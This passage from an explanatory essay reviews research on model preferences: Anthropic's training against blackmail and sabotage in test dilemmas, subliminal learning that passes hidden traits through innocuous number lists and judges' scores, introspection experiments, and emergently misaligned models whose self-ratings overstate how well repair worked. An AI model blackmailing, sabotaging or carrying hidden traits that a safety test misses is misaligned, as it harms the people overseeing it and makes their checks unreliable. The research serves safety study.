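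These results are a reason to be careful with the word "forgotten". A developer who tested the inoculated model in the ordinary way would conclude that it had barely learned the bad behaviour or had since lost it, but the right prompt would still produce it. Similarly, a model that fails to describe its training data when asked directly may still have that knowledge, and may fail only because the question was too unlike the conditions of training.

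### What kind of training carries over?

Developers can also use an instruction to write the training examples, then delete the instruction before training. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) did this in *Teaching Claude Why* at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. They wanted to stop Claude from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of these tests.

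They first trained the model on about 10,000 examples in which an assistant faced a similar temptation and did not give in, but the rate fell only to 15%. They then had a model write the responses under an extra instruction, such as one that encouraged openness and respect for rules, and deleted the instruction before training on them. These responses were more likely to explain the ethical reasons for acting well, and the rate fell to about 3%.

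A dataset that looked much less like the test worked better still. In it, a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave advice. Training on 3 million tokens of this dataset achieved as much as 85 million tokens of examples modelled on the test. As the final step in making the dataset, Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document that describes how Claude should behave and why. Without this step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%.

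Kutasov and colleagues conclude that models learn more from the reasons for good behaviour than from examples alone. The results fit that conclusion, but the rewriting may also have improved the answers in other ways, and the researchers say they cannot fully explain several of their findings. In a separate experiment, they trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs. The rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail.

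Deleting the instruction also removes part of the source. Someone who had only the finished training files would see thoughtful answers, but not the instruction that shaped them. The number lists that made a model favour cats are missing their instruction too.

### Did the model ever have the episode?

A person can forget only what was once in their memory. The philosopher Matthew Frise writes that forgetting looks like "a wearing down of memory connections", and a connection that never formed cannot wear down. A student who daydreams through a lecture and then fails the exam has not forgotten the lecture, because they took in little of it.

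The patients in the photograph study took in the biographies, since they could not have come to favour the good man without registering which man was good. For a short time, they could probably also have answered questions about him, as Claparède's patient sometimes could about her story. It is therefore fair to say that they forgot the biographies, even if their brains never formed a lasting memory of them.

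In at least some cases, a model also processes the meaning of its training texts. The shift in the reactions study followed the belief behind the sentences and not just their wording. A model can answer questions about a text while it is part of the input, but nobody asks any during training. The software computes the activations, uses them to adjust the weights and discards them. After that, the model retains only what the adjusted weights can reproduce of the episode.

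The most influential philosophical account of what it takes to remember an event is the causal theory, which C. B. Martin and Max Deutscher set out in 1966. As Michaelian and Robins summarise it in *Beyond the causal theory?*, a person remembers an event if he experienced it, he now represents it to himself, and the experience caused the representation in the right way.

The last condition needs the words "in the right way" to exclude relearning. Suppose Roger goes to a magic show and tells his friend Lane about it. An accident then wipes out Roger's memory, and Lane tells him about the show. Roger can now describe the show partly because he saw it, but he has relearned the event and does not remember it. Martin and Deutscher therefore required a memory trace, an internal state that the experience leaves behind and that supplies the content of the later memory. By the same reasoning, a model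 that correctly named its training data after reading a paper about itself would not be remembering the training.

A trained preference on its own does not meet these conditions. Whether a model experiences anything is disputed, but even if processing a text counts as experiencing it, a model that picks tea is not representing any past event. The training did cause the choice through a lasting internal state. But Martin and Deutscher also required the trace to represent the event, which rules out cases in which an experience leaves behind something other than a memory. Deutscher (2017), in *Memory*, describes the idea that people remember an event only to the extent that they keep something with a matching structure. The weight w in the one-weight model has no such structure, since two quite different texts leave it at exactly the same value.

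The one-weight model has not forgotten its training text, because it could never have reproduced the text after the update. Whether a large model has forgotten its text depends on whether it could reproduce it straight after training, and there is little evidence about that. Large models can recite some of their training texts, especially famous passages that appeared many times. The reactions study gives less reason to expect recitation. Training went through the data up to eight times, which would help a model memorise it, but ended early if the model stopped getting better at predicting reactions it had not seen. That rule favours learning the general manner of the reactions over learning particular sentences.

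Kutasov and colleagues come closest to testing recall. After training, they asked models factual questions about the constitution. Models trained on documents answered better than models trained on the same content as conversations. The models that recalled more also tended to behave better in the blackmail test. In the photograph study, by contrast, the preference remained although the facts were gone. However, Kutasov and colleagues' questions were about the content of the constitution, so a model could answer them all without knowing which documents it had learned from, or that it had learned from documents at all.

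A fairly simple, direct test would be to compare, after each pass through the data, the probability the model gives to an exact training sentence with the probability it gives to equally natural sentences it never saw. If the training sentences gained an advantage and then lost it during further training on something else, while the preference remained, it would be reasonable to say that the model had forgotten them. If they never gained an advantage, it would be more accurate to say that the model had not recorded them. The test would also need a series of careful prompts, because inoculation shows that some traits appear only under the right conditions.

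Even a model that passed this test might not know where the sentences came from. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case from Martin and Deutscher in which a painter paints a scene he thinks is imaginary, but which exactly matches one he saw as a child. Many philosophers would say that he remembers the scene, but he doesn't know that he does. A model that completed a training sentence word for word could be in the same position.

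Many philosophers of memory now reject the idea that people store each experience separately. On the view that the encyclopedia calls dominant, experiences blend together by altering the strengths of connections in a shared network, much as training alters a model's weights. The philosopher Sarah Robins objects that such a network could not single out the one event that a person is remembering. A common reply is that the network can still produce a distinct representation of that event when the person recalls it, even though it stored nothing distinct. If that is right, blended storage does not by itself prevent a model from having had an episode, and what matters is again whether the model can reconstruct it.

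Some philosophers have dropped the causal condition altogether. According to the simulation theory, a person who accurately imagines a past event remembers it, as long as the imagining is reliable. This would make it much easier for a model to count as remembering. If a model could reliably work out from its own leanings what its training data had been like, that might be memory under the simulation theory, but it would be a good inference under the causal theory. The stricter causal standard is more useful for finding the source of a preference, because an inference that any outsider could make from the preference alone gives us no information about what the weights have kept.

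### Infancy, instinct and facts without sources

People without dense amnesia also have preferences whose sources they have forgotten. Most adults remember almost nothing of their first two or three years, although those years gave them a language, attachments to people and some of their tastes. Unlike memory loss from brain damage, this infantile amnesia is normal, as is a model's inability to describe its training data. But small children can remember events for weeks or months, so they form memories that later become inaccessible. A model would match them only if it could reproduce its training texts for a while and then lost that ability during later training.

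Comparing a trained preference to an inherited disposition avoids assuming that there was ever a memory to lose. A newborn prefers sweet tastes to bitter ones because of what happened to its ancestors, which it cannot remember because it was not there. The one-weight model is much like the newborn, since repeated small adjustments have left it with only a preference. The comparison works less well for a large model, because the same network that now has the preference also processed every training text and may have kept parts of some of them.

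The most ordinary comparison is with facts whose sources people have forgotten. Nearly everyone knows that Paris is the capital of France, but hardly anyone can say where they learned it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Memory* lists a related puzzle, the problem of forgotten evidence. The problem is whether people are still justified in a belief when they no longer remember what supported it, which assumes that there was once some evidence. That fits the model trained on documents about the constitution, because the documents gave reasons and the model could still state much of what they contained. But the few hundred complaints about late buses that another model trained on were never evidence that it was incapable of answering factual questions.

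## How can a preference arrive through data that never mentions it?

Unlike the complaints about late buses, which expressed the attitude that the model adopted, the number lists that made Qwen2.5-7B favour cats expressed no attitude to anything. This is an example of subliminal learning, in which a student model acquires a trait of a teacher model by training on data that the teacher generated but that never mentions the trait. Alex Cloud and colleagues first described the effect in 2025, and several groups have since repeated the experiment, varied it and tried to explain it.

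### From a love of cats to a list of numbers

The experiment needs two copies of one model, a teacher and a student. As Nief and colleagues describe it, the experimenters give the teacher a system prompt such as "You love cats. You think about cats all the time," but do not train it. They ask it thousands of times to continue a short sequence, such as 378, 232, 489, 550, with more random three-digit numbers. A filter discards every reply that contains anything except numbers and separators. The experimenters then train the student on the requests and the remaining replies, without the prompt about cats, and ask it their 50 questions about favourite animals.

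Training on any number lists might change a model's answers, so a control student trains on lists that the same model wrote without being told to have a favourite. In *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, the control student named Donald Trump in about 0.06% of its answers, while the student whose teacher had a pro-Trump prompt named him in about 78%. But when Qwen trained on lists from teachers prompted to favour elephants, dogs or tigers, it named those animals less often than the control did. Ministral-8B showed almost no effect for any animal or person.

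The lists look ordinary. In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, Hadley and Gultepe (2026) print a reply from a small Google model prompted to love owls. Given 988, 86, 218, 192 and 483, the model returned those five numbers in two different orders. The reproduction study trained a statistical classifier to tell such lists from control lists. The classifier scored 0.53, where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. Hadley and Gultepe also report that in Cloud's experiments, models with hundreds or thousands of the lists in their input could not identify the animal. The lists must still differ from the control lists, or training on them could not have a different effect. The difference is presumably a slight bias in which numbers the teacher writes, too weak to notice in any one list but repeated across 10,000 of them.

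Preferences can also pass through data other than numbers. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, used words such as people's names, minerals and musical instruments instead, and the students still picked up animal preferences. Summaries of news stories worked too, but erratically. One student named the whale in nearly 100% of its answers, while a teacher that preferred giraffes had no effect. Even faithful paraphrases of ordinary text can pass on a preference, according to *You Didn't Have to Say it like That* (2026). Only two of the five traits in that study transferred strongly, and its checks could not rule out slight differences in meaning between the paraphrases.

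A teacher model can pass on skills in the same way. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to count letters, then had it answer everyday requests unrelated to spelling. Training a student on those answers raised its letter-counting accuracy from 27.3% to 44.1%, and to 59.8% when the researchers confined the adapters to one part of the model. A control student trained on the original model's answers stayed at about 27%.

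### Why imitation can carry more than it shows

Shared weights explain why training on numbers can change a model's answers about animals, but not why the student moves towards the teacher's favourite rather than in a random direction. Cloud and colleagues' explanation depends on the student and teacher starting with identical weights. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (Zhang and Chen, 2026), a paper mainly about quantum models, sets out the core of this explanation in a form that also applies to ordinary models.

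Suppose that acquiring the trait moved the teacher's weights by D, a list with one number for each weight. Let J be a table of sensitivities, which gives how much each output on the unrelated data changes when each weight changes slightly. If D is small, the teacher's outputs on that data have changed by about JD. The student has not moved yet, so JD is also the gap between its outputs and the teacher's. One step of training to close the gap moves the student by

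student's move = s × J′JD

where s is the step size and J′ is J with its rows and columns swapped. To check whether the student moved towards the teacher, multiply the two moves together weight by weight and add up the results:

D′ × (s × J′JD) = s × (sum of the squares of the entries of JD)

Squares are never negative, so this first step cannot move the student away from the teacher, whatever the data are about. The result is zero only if the teacher's change does not affect the outputs on the unrelated data at all.

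A simple example is a model with two weights that answers an input (a, b) with a times the first weight plus b times the second, so its sensitivity to the weights is the input itself. Acquiring the trait moved the teacher's weights by D = (1, 0), and the student trains on an unrelated input, (1, 2). The teacher's answer to that input is higher than the student's by 1 × 1 + 2 × 0 = 1. With a step size of 0.1, the student's weights move by 0.1 × 1 × (1, 2) = (0.1, 0.2). A question about the trait, represented by the input (1, 0), was not in the student's training data, but the student's answer to it rises by 0.1, in the same direction as the teacher's, which rose by 1.

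If training continues until the student matches the teacher on (1, 2), the student's total move is (0.2, 0.4). Its answer about the trait has risen by only 0.2, and it has also changed a weight that the teacher never changed. Adding a second training input, (1, −2), would remove the ambiguity, because only the teacher's own move, (1, 0), matches the teacher on both inputs. Varied data can therefore determine a hidden change that one example leaves mostly undetermined.

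A student with a different starting point might represent the same unrelated input as (−1, 2). If its answer is also 1 below the teacher's, it moves by (−0.1, 0.2), and its answer to the trait question falls by 0.1. The student fits the training data as usual but moves away from the trait. The argument therefore predicts that lists from one kind of model will not reliably influence another kind. Dubiński and colleagues report that, in Cloud's experiments, an owl preference did not pass from GPT-4.1 to Qwen.

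The guarantee applies to the weights as a whole, not to every answer. On a question represented by (1, −1), the teacher's answer would rise by 1, but the student's would fall by 0.1 after its first step. Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, describe a case in which the student's answer cannot move in the opposite direction to the teacher's, because the teacher learned the trait in a single small step on the same question that later tests the student. D then points along that question's sensitivities, as it does for (1, 0) in the example. A real teacher's trait comes from much more than one question, so an elephant teacher can make its student name elephants less often without contradicting the theory.

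The cat experiment also doesn't match the algebra's starting point, a change in the teacher's weights, because the teacher was given only a system prompt. Cloud and colleagues did find the effect with fine-tuned teachers, which fit the argument better. For a prompted teacher, the argument works only if the prompt acts much like a small change in the weights.

Real training also takes many steps, and researchers have mostly studied this in small image classifiers. In the standard experiment, a teacher learns to read handwritten digits, and a student with the same starting weights learns only to copy extra outputs that play no part in naming digits. The student still learns to read digits. In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026), students averaged 55% correct, where guessing would give about 10%, but single runs ranged from 26% to 76%. About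 78% of the training steps pointed in a direction that helped with digits, but the average alignment was only 0.0075, on a scale where 0 means unrelated directions and 1 means identical ones. Almost all of each step was therefore irrelevant to reading digits, and the skill came from a small helpful component that recurred across many steps.

Zhang and Chen found two limits in similar networks. As the teacher moved further from the shared start, its students at first learned more and then less, because J no longer described the outputs well. In another test, they taught the teacher to confuse trousers with sandals and trained students only on its outputs for digits. Students with a simple, narrow design picked up about 41% of the confusion, but those with a convolutional design, common for images, picked up essentially none, because in those networks learning the confusion barely affected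 the teacher's outputs for digits.

### Competing accounts of the signal

The algebra shows that a trait can be transmitted, but not what carries it in a language model. In 2025, Amir Zur and colleagues proposed that entangled tokens carry it. A language model scores many tokens using far fewer internal dimensions, so it cannot raise the probability of one token without affecting others. In their example, raising the probability of "owl" also raises that of "087". A teacher prompted to like owls would then write "087" slightly more often, and a student that learned to write "087" would become slightly more likely to say "owl".

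Two findings suggest that this account is incomplete. Simon Schrodi and colleagues found that students still acquired the preference when the training data contained no entangled tokens. Blank and colleagues add that a student with a preference for cats never names the cat as its least favourite animal, which it should sometimes do if training had only made the word "cat" more likely.

Schrodi and colleagues instead traced the effect to divergence tokens, the few places in the lists where teachers with different favourites would write different numbers. At most positions, an owl teacher and a cat teacher would write the same thing, so the student can learn nothing there about which teacher wrote the list. Excluding the divergence tokens from training eliminates the effect. This is good evidence about where the signal lies in the data, but it does not explain why predicting one digit rather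 than another should make a student favour owls.

Blank and colleagues propose that the prompt about cats shifts the teacher's activations in a fairly constant direction, and that the student learns a similar shift because it helps predict the teacher's numbers. When they removed this direction from the teacher while it wrote the lists, nearly all of the effect disappeared. Their account also predicts which preferences will transfer. For raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, adding the direction to the untrained model did not make it favour the animal, and neither did training on the number lists.

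Hadley and Gultepe ask why owls and numbers should be connected inside a model. The connection could be meaningful. For example, a teacher that prefers cats might write more nines because people say that cats have nine lives. Or the connection could be an accident of the weights, which the student shares only because it is a copy of the same model. They call transfer through such accidental connections non-semantic distillation. To test for it, they added random noise to a model's weights and used the noisy model as both teacher and student. Noise should weaken meaningful connections but create more accidental ones. With the noise, the change in preference was 1.9 times as large in Google's Gemma model and 1.3 times as large in Llama. This favours the accidental explanation, though noise might also make a model easier to shift for other reasons. Hadley and Gultepe do not claim to have shown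 that accidental connections drive the effect in unaltered models.

They also found evidence against a purely steering-vector account. When they trained a single steering vector instead of a whole adapter on lists from prompted teachers, it did not reliably pass on the preference. Dubiński and colleagues' best single vector raised letter counting to 48.8%, compared with 59.8% for their best student. In Blank and colleagues' own experiments, undoing the learned shift in a trained student removed only somewhat over half of the preference, so something else may account for the rest.

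Apart from entangled tokens, these explanations are more compatible than they seem. Divergence tokens describe where the signal is in the data, steering vectors describe much of what some student models learn from it, and accidental connections would explain why the numbers are related to the animal at all.

### Wolves for Qwen, but not for ChatGPT

The title of Nief and colleagues' paper calls subliminal learning a LoRA artifact, and their main evidence is that the effect changes with the adapter's rank. Qwen named the wolf in 8.9% of answers before training. After training on a wolf teacher's lists, it named the wolf in 1.0% of answers at rank 2, 20.8% at rank 8, 50.4% at rank 32 and 10.3% at rank 512. The effect for cats also rose and then fell as rank increased, but it peaked at rank 8. There was no effect for dolphins at any rank. When the researchers trained all the weights instead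 of an adapter, the effect disappeared. Blank and colleagues also found no effect from full fine-tuning in three different models.

Nief and colleagues suggest that a student can match the lists by memorising which numbers are common or by adopting the teacher's preference, which happens to produce those numbers. A large adapter may have enough capacity to memorise, which would explain the falling side of the curve, but they leave open why a given training run ends in one solution or the other.

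The system prompt matters even more than the rank. The table gives the share of answers that named the wolf, for rank-32 students trained and tested under different system prompts.

| Prompt in training | Tested as Qwen | Tested with no prompt | Tested as ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 50.4% | 12.9% | 19.9% |
| ChatGPT | 0.7% | 13.0% | 95.7% |
| None | 2.3% | 16.0% | 18.8% |

The 19.9% in the top row probably comes from the ChatGPT prompt itself rather than from a remnant of the preference, since a student that trained with no system prompt scored almost the same when tested as ChatGPT. The contrast is sharpest in the middle row, where the same weights produced wolf answers 95.7% of the time under one prompt and 0.7% under another, although the two prompts differ only in the names of the assistant and its maker. A matching prompt is not always enough, since students trained and tested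 as ChatGPT learned nothing from owl lists.

Nief and colleagues traced this dependence to particular words. When they switched the adapter on only while the model processed the name "Qwen" in the system prompt, most of the cat preference came back. When they switched it on everywhere except at that name, very little of the preference remained. The student had apparently linked the preference to a word in every training example. Egan and colleagues found a similar effect with other data. Students trained on step-by-step reasoning showed little animal preference until the test questions also asked for step-by-step reasoning.

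Calling the effect an artifact is still too strong if that implies it exists only with LoRA. The effect was clear in the image classifiers, where all the weights were trained. The most consistent results in language models come from OpenAI's fine-tuning service, whose method OpenAI does not disclose. LoRA is a common way to fine-tune, so an effect confined to it would still matter to many developers.

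Results also conflict between laboratories, so a null result in one setup is weak evidence about another. Nief and colleagues saw almost no subliminal learning in Llama-3.1-8B, while Hadley and Gultepe report that the same model named the teacher's animal almost 100% of the time. Hadley and Gultepe used three times as many lists and, going by their settings, about eleven times as many weight updates, which may explain the difference. Blank and colleagues found that plain gradient steps, the kind in the algebra above, did not produce the effect, which required an optimizer that rescales the step for each weight. Nief and colleagues got similar results with both methods.

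### Emerald teachers and biased judges

If the links between numbers and preferences were wholly accidental, related preferences should have no more in common than unrelated ones. Zhao and Zhong (2026) tested this in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* by measuring how each teacher changed a student's probability of giving 30 possible answers, not just the teacher's favourite. After a student trained on lists from a teacher whose favourite colour was emerald, its probability of answering "green" grew by a larger factor than its probability of answering "emerald". The probabilities of related colours, cities and animals tended to rise together in all 30 settings they tried, and broadly similar groupings appeared in five models.

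The teacher's favourite answer gained the most in about a quarter of the 900 cases, and another answer gained more in the remaining 678. With 30 answers, chance alone would put the favourite first only once in 30 times. The lists therefore contain real but imprecise information about the teacher's instruction.

These findings count against Hadley and Gultepe's suggestion that prompts about tigers and about lions need not produce similar lists. Zhao and Zhong found that similar instructions tended to shift the numbers in similar ways. Both groups could still be partly right. The link between green and particular numbers may be an accident of the weights, but "emerald" and "green" put a model into similar internal states, so their accidental effects would also be similar. Zhao and Zhong's work shows that the effect has a structure, but not that it is robust, because they used rank-8 adapters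 and measured probabilities, which can shift without changing what the student answers.

A preference can also pass through an even narrower channel, the scores used in reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, a model writes its own attempts, and the ones that score well become more probable. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) had small student models write lists of numbers or invented syllables. The judge was a copy of the student, prompted or further trained to prefer one animal. It scored eight attempts at each request, and the student never saw anything the judge wrote. Kim and Choi compared each run with another in which the judge preferred a different animal.

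Kim and Choi tried 48 combinations of student, judge, type of list and pair of animals, and excluded two because the students' lists were unsuitable. In 17, the student's preference moved reliably towards its judge's animal, including some in which the student wrote only numbers. When they removed only the part of the scores where the two judges differed, the transfer stopped. The shifts were very small. In their example of the scale, the relative probability of the two animals' names changed by about 7%. The students mostly still named the same animals as before.

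The explanation resembles the one for imitation. A judge is biased towards certain attempts, and training the student to make those attempts more probable changes weights that also affect its answer about animals. The student moves towards the judge's animal only if this training happens to change those weights in the right direction. Judges from a different model family favoured different attempts, and Kim and Choi detected no transfer from them.

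Some of the biases were less hidden than those in the number lists. Judges of syllables favoured strings that shared letters with their animal's name. Judges of numbers favoured larger or smaller numbers depending on the animal, in an order unrelated to the animals' real sizes. Most of these size preferences remained when the researchers changed the prompt from loving the animal to hating it, and judges with the hostile prompt still produced transfer in three of six settings, compared with five of six for the loving prompt. Much of the signal therefore came from the animal's name being in the judge's prompt, not from any attitude towards the animal.

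Subliminal learning can thus happen through reinforcement learning as well as through copying a teacher's text, but the effect looks no more robust. Transfer still depended on a judge closely related to the student, and most combinations showed no reliable shift.

### A lesson that never contained a reason

The patients in the 1985 photograph study understood the biographies when they heard them, so they had reasons for their preference but later forgot them. A patient who recovered his memory of the biographies could explain why he liked the good man. A student model trained on number lists never had such reasons. Being able to recite all 10,000 lists would not help it explain why it names cats, and reading them would not help a person explain it either.

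In both cases, a preference outlasts the episode that produced it. The patients cannot justify their preference because they have forgotten the episode. The student could not justify its preference even with perfect recall, because neither it nor anyone else could have understood at the time what it was learning.

Evaluative conditioning is a closer comparison, because it also gives people no reason for a preference. But the dementia patients saw the face they came to like, followed by one they already liked, whereas the number lists contained no mention of cats. The only thing in the procedure that favoured cats was the teacher's prompt, which the student never saw. The results with hostile judges suggest that in some setups even the prompt need not favour the animal.

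Number lists can influence a student model only because it is a copy of the model that wrote them, with the same accidental links between digits and animals. No two people begin with identical brains, so a person could not acquire a friend's taste in animals from the friend's random numbers in this way.

### Does it count as a lasting preference?

The wolf student's preference will not weaken with time alone, because the student's weights are fixed. But it holds up poorly when circumstances change, since replacing the name in the student's system prompt is enough to remove it.

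Boswell, the man with almost no memory for facts, had likes and dislikes that carried over from meeting people in person to choosing among photographs. That is a much larger change than switching from "You are Qwen" to "You are ChatGPT".

This dependence on the prompt matters more for some uses of the model than for others. Someone who always keeps Qwen's default prompt would see the same preference for wolves every day and could reasonably call it stable. A company that writes its own system prompt might never see it, and a safety test run with that prompt would not find it. Training gave this model a narrow preference for wolves that appears when its prompt calls it Qwen.

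## Can a model say what preferences it has been given?

A test of whether a model knows its preference needs a question whose answer does not simply display that preference. Asking the wolf-trained student for its favourite animal therefore would not work. The preference must also be one that nobody could guess, because a model that described common tastes would often be right about its own.

### Choosing condos for Macbeth

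Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, met both conditions with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, two OpenAI models from 2024 that are now far behind current ones. They made up 100 agents, each a fictional person with one kind of decision to make. Macbeth, for example, was shopping for a condo, and Thor for a refrigerator. The two options in a decision always differed on the same five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height. For each agent, the researchers drew five weights at random between −100 and +100, and the agent chose whichever option had the higher score:

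score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄ + w₅x₅

Each w is the weight on an attribute, and each x is the option's value on that attribute, rescaled so that feet and dollars are comparable. Suppose Macbeth's weights are +80 for ceiling height, −40 for floor area and 0 for everything else. A condo with the highest ceiling (1) and the largest floor area (1) scores 40. One with a lower ceiling (0.2) and the smallest floor area (0) scores 16, so Macbeth chooses the larger condo even though he prefers less floor area.

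The researchers trained the models on 50 choices by each agent, 5,000 in all, and no example stated a weight. They then had the models make 50 new choices for each agent and estimated the learned weights by calculating which ones best fit those choices. The learned weights correlated with the intended ones at .84 for GPT-4o and .87 for GPT-4o-mini (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one).

In separate conversations, the researchers asked the models to imagine making a decision as one of the agents, but to state only how heavily they weighted each attribute. The models could not see their earlier choices, so they could not work out the weights from them. Their reported weights correlated with the learned ones at .54 for GPT-4o and .50 for GPT-4o-mini. Reports from the original models, which had not trained on the choices, correlated with the same learned weights at only .10 and −.01,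 so common sense about what people want in a condo explains very little of the result.

A correlation of .54 is moderate, meaning that the reports account for about 29% of the variation in the learned weights. After Plunkett and colleagues trained the models on correct reports for half of the agents, the correlations for the other half rose to .74 and .75. They note that the highest correlation found for people describing their own choices is about .80.

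The training also improved the models' reports about 100 new agents whose tastes nobody had taught them, from .46 to .71 for GPT-4o and from .40 to .70 for GPT-4o-mini. These figures are weaker evidence of self-knowledge, because a model that uses common sense to choose a breakfast cereal for Jean Valjean can use the same common sense to say what mattered in the choice.

The trained models may simply have learned facts about the characters, for example that Macbeth likes high ceilings, and used those facts both to choose and to report. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that training on choices could have produced accurate reports as a side effect, without introspection. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, similarly distinguish retrieving a stored description of oneself from monitoring the process that makes a decision. Either would count as preference knowledge,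 but the distinction matters when a developer asks about some other tendency, because the model may have stored no description of it.

### Preferences that a model cannot yet describe

A model can learn to make the intended choices before it can describe them accurately. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) repeated the experiment with Alibaba's open Qwen3 models, in five sizes from 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters. After 1,000 training steps, the largest model's choices matched the intended weights at .82, but its reports correlated with its own choices at only .25. By step 3,000, these figures had risen to .92 and .83. The training consisted only of choices, so the model developed the ability to report without any practice at reporting.

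All the models learned to choose well, but in this comparison of sizes only the largest showed signs of learning to report its new preferences. In the models with 4 billion and 8 billion weights, the correlation between reports and choices became negative, so the models tended to report the reverse of what they favoured. A model can therefore have a strong preference and describe it less accurately than a random guess would. Atkinson and colleagues cannot fully explain the negative correlation.

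Where the preference is stored may partly explain the delay. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, 64 in the largest Qwen3 model. When the researchers removed the adapter from successive layers, they found that the information about preferences was five or six layers earlier at step 3,000 than at step 1,000. They suspect that the parts of the network that put information into words can use a preference only if it is available early enough.

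The researchers tested this idea on the 14-billion-weight model, which could not report its preferences accurately after ordinary training. When they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers, its reports became much more accurate. A model may therefore fail to describe a preference because training stored it where it is hard to report, rather than because the model has forgotten it.

Atkinson and colleagues also checked whether the choices and the reports relied on the same weights. They trained 32 pairs of small adapters, each pair on one new character's tastes. They added one adapter from each pair to the model that reported accurately and the other to the model that did not. They then estimated how much each part of an adapter contributed to choosing and to reporting. The patterns for choosing and reporting had an average similarity of .34 in the accurate reporters and .08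 in the inaccurate ones, where 1 means identical. The two groups overlapped, so this measure cannot show whether a particular model is reliable. But the difference suggests that accurate reports rely on the same stored preference that guides the choices.

In all these tests the models had to answer immediately. When Atkinson and colleagues let the largest model reason in writing first, its reports stayed fairly accurate throughout training, although they tried this in only one training run. The model may have been able to try out a few choices in its reasoning and describe the pattern, much as someone might discover a dislike of low ceilings by imagining several flats. It would still know its preference, but from observing its choices rather than from direct access to the preference.

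### One direction may produce both answers

Models can also describe much broader tendencies. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained models to take risky options and found that the models then called themselves risk-seeking, although no training example had described them that way. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025), Wang, Engels and colleagues repeated this with Google's Gemma 3 12B and recorded what the LoRA adapter added to the model's activations at 40 tokens, half from a training example and half from an account of the Battle of Trafalgar. Nearly all the additions lay along the same line, so the adapter worked much like a steering vector.

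Wang and colleagues then trained a steering vector without an adapter, and the model identified its attitude to risk at least as well as it had with one. For a model trained to be cautious, they also listed the words that the learned direction made most probable. These included "cautious" and words for "reduction" in several languages, but also "clarinet", which has no obvious connection to caution.

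Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, found that even the smallest possible adapter was enough for a model to describe its trained preference. They trained a rank-1 adapter on a single layer of another Gemma model, using examples of risky decisions, and asked the model questions such as "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?" All of its answers correctly described it as risk-seeking. A single steering vector extracted from the adapter gave the same result.

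These findings support a deflationary reading of the models' self-descriptions. Suppose the learned direction makes everything connected with risk more probable. A model choosing between a certain $50 and a gamble would then be more likely to choose the gamble, and if asked what it prefers, it would be more likely to say "risk". That description would be true, but the model would not have reached it by examining its choices or whatever produces them.

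*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) gives a similar example. If researchers stimulate a model to say "love" and ask what it is thinking about, it may say it is thinking about love without having recognised anything about its own state beforehand. Lindsey says a description shows introspective awareness only if it is accurate and depends causally on the state it describes. That dependence must be internal, not a result of the model reading its own earlier output, and the model must represent the state as its own before or while describing it. The risk-seeking models' descriptions are accurate and seem to depend internally on the learned direction, but the experiments do not show that the models represent risk-seeking as a fact about themselves.

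A simple check would be to ask a model trained to prefer risk what a typical investor prefers. If it also answered "risk" for the investor, the direction would probably be affecting all its answers on the subject. If it answered "safety" for the investor and "risk" for itself, it would have linked the tendency to itself in particular.

The directions do not seem to give a model a general ability to describe itself. Bozoukov and colleagues also trained a model to write insecure code, and the direction it learned was almost unrelated to the one for risk. When they used a vector from one task in the other, only 10% to 22% of the answers correctly described the model.

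One constant direction cannot explain the results with the fictional agents, because the same model had to favour different things for Macbeth and for Thor. But a similar mechanism might explain them. Wang and colleagues taught a model what certain code names stood for by using vectors that acted only on the tokens of each name. Training on Macbeth's choices could likewise have attached his preferences to the word "Macbeth", making them available for both choosing and reporting. The Qwen3 model at step 1,000 could already use the preferences to choose but could not report them, so this sharing isn't automatic.

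### Self-ratings before and after repair

If self-descriptions depend on a model's current tendencies, further training that changes those tendencies should also change the self-descriptions. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff, 2026) tested this with three sizes of GPT-4.1. The researchers trained some models on 800 trivia questions with wrong answers and others on 6,000 coding tasks with insecure solutions. Both groups became emergently misaligned, meaning they gave harmful answers on unrelated subjects. The researchers then trained the same models on correct answers or secure code to reverse the misalignment.

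At each stage, the researchers asked the models to rate themselves on six pairs of traits, such as good or evil and honest or dishonest. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average self-rating for misalignment rose from .04 to .53 after the bad training and fell to .19 after the repair. Across 15 models, self-rated harmfulness correlated at .79 with the harmfulness of the models' answers, as scored by another model.

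The fall after the repair is useful evidence, because there is no obvious reason why a model that had merely memorised a bad description of itself would drop it after training on trivia. But the original models call themselves harmless, so a model that has learned to give wrong answers might call itself harmful for that reason alone, and training on right answers would undo the effect. This explanation fits the models trained on insecure code less naturally, but their self-ratings also changed less. Vaugrante and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have learned to describe themselves as misaligned without examining anything.

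The self-ratings also improved more than the behaviour did. In the models trained on wrong trivia answers, self-rated harmfulness fell from .62 to .14 on average after the repair, while measured harmfulness fell only from .71 to .43. The two scales are not strictly comparable, because the measured score counted only the most harmful of ten answers to each prompt. But the two smaller models still gave many harmful answers after their self-ratings had dropped, so a developer who relied on the ratings would have overestimated how well the repair had worked.

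### Training an adapter to draw out descriptions

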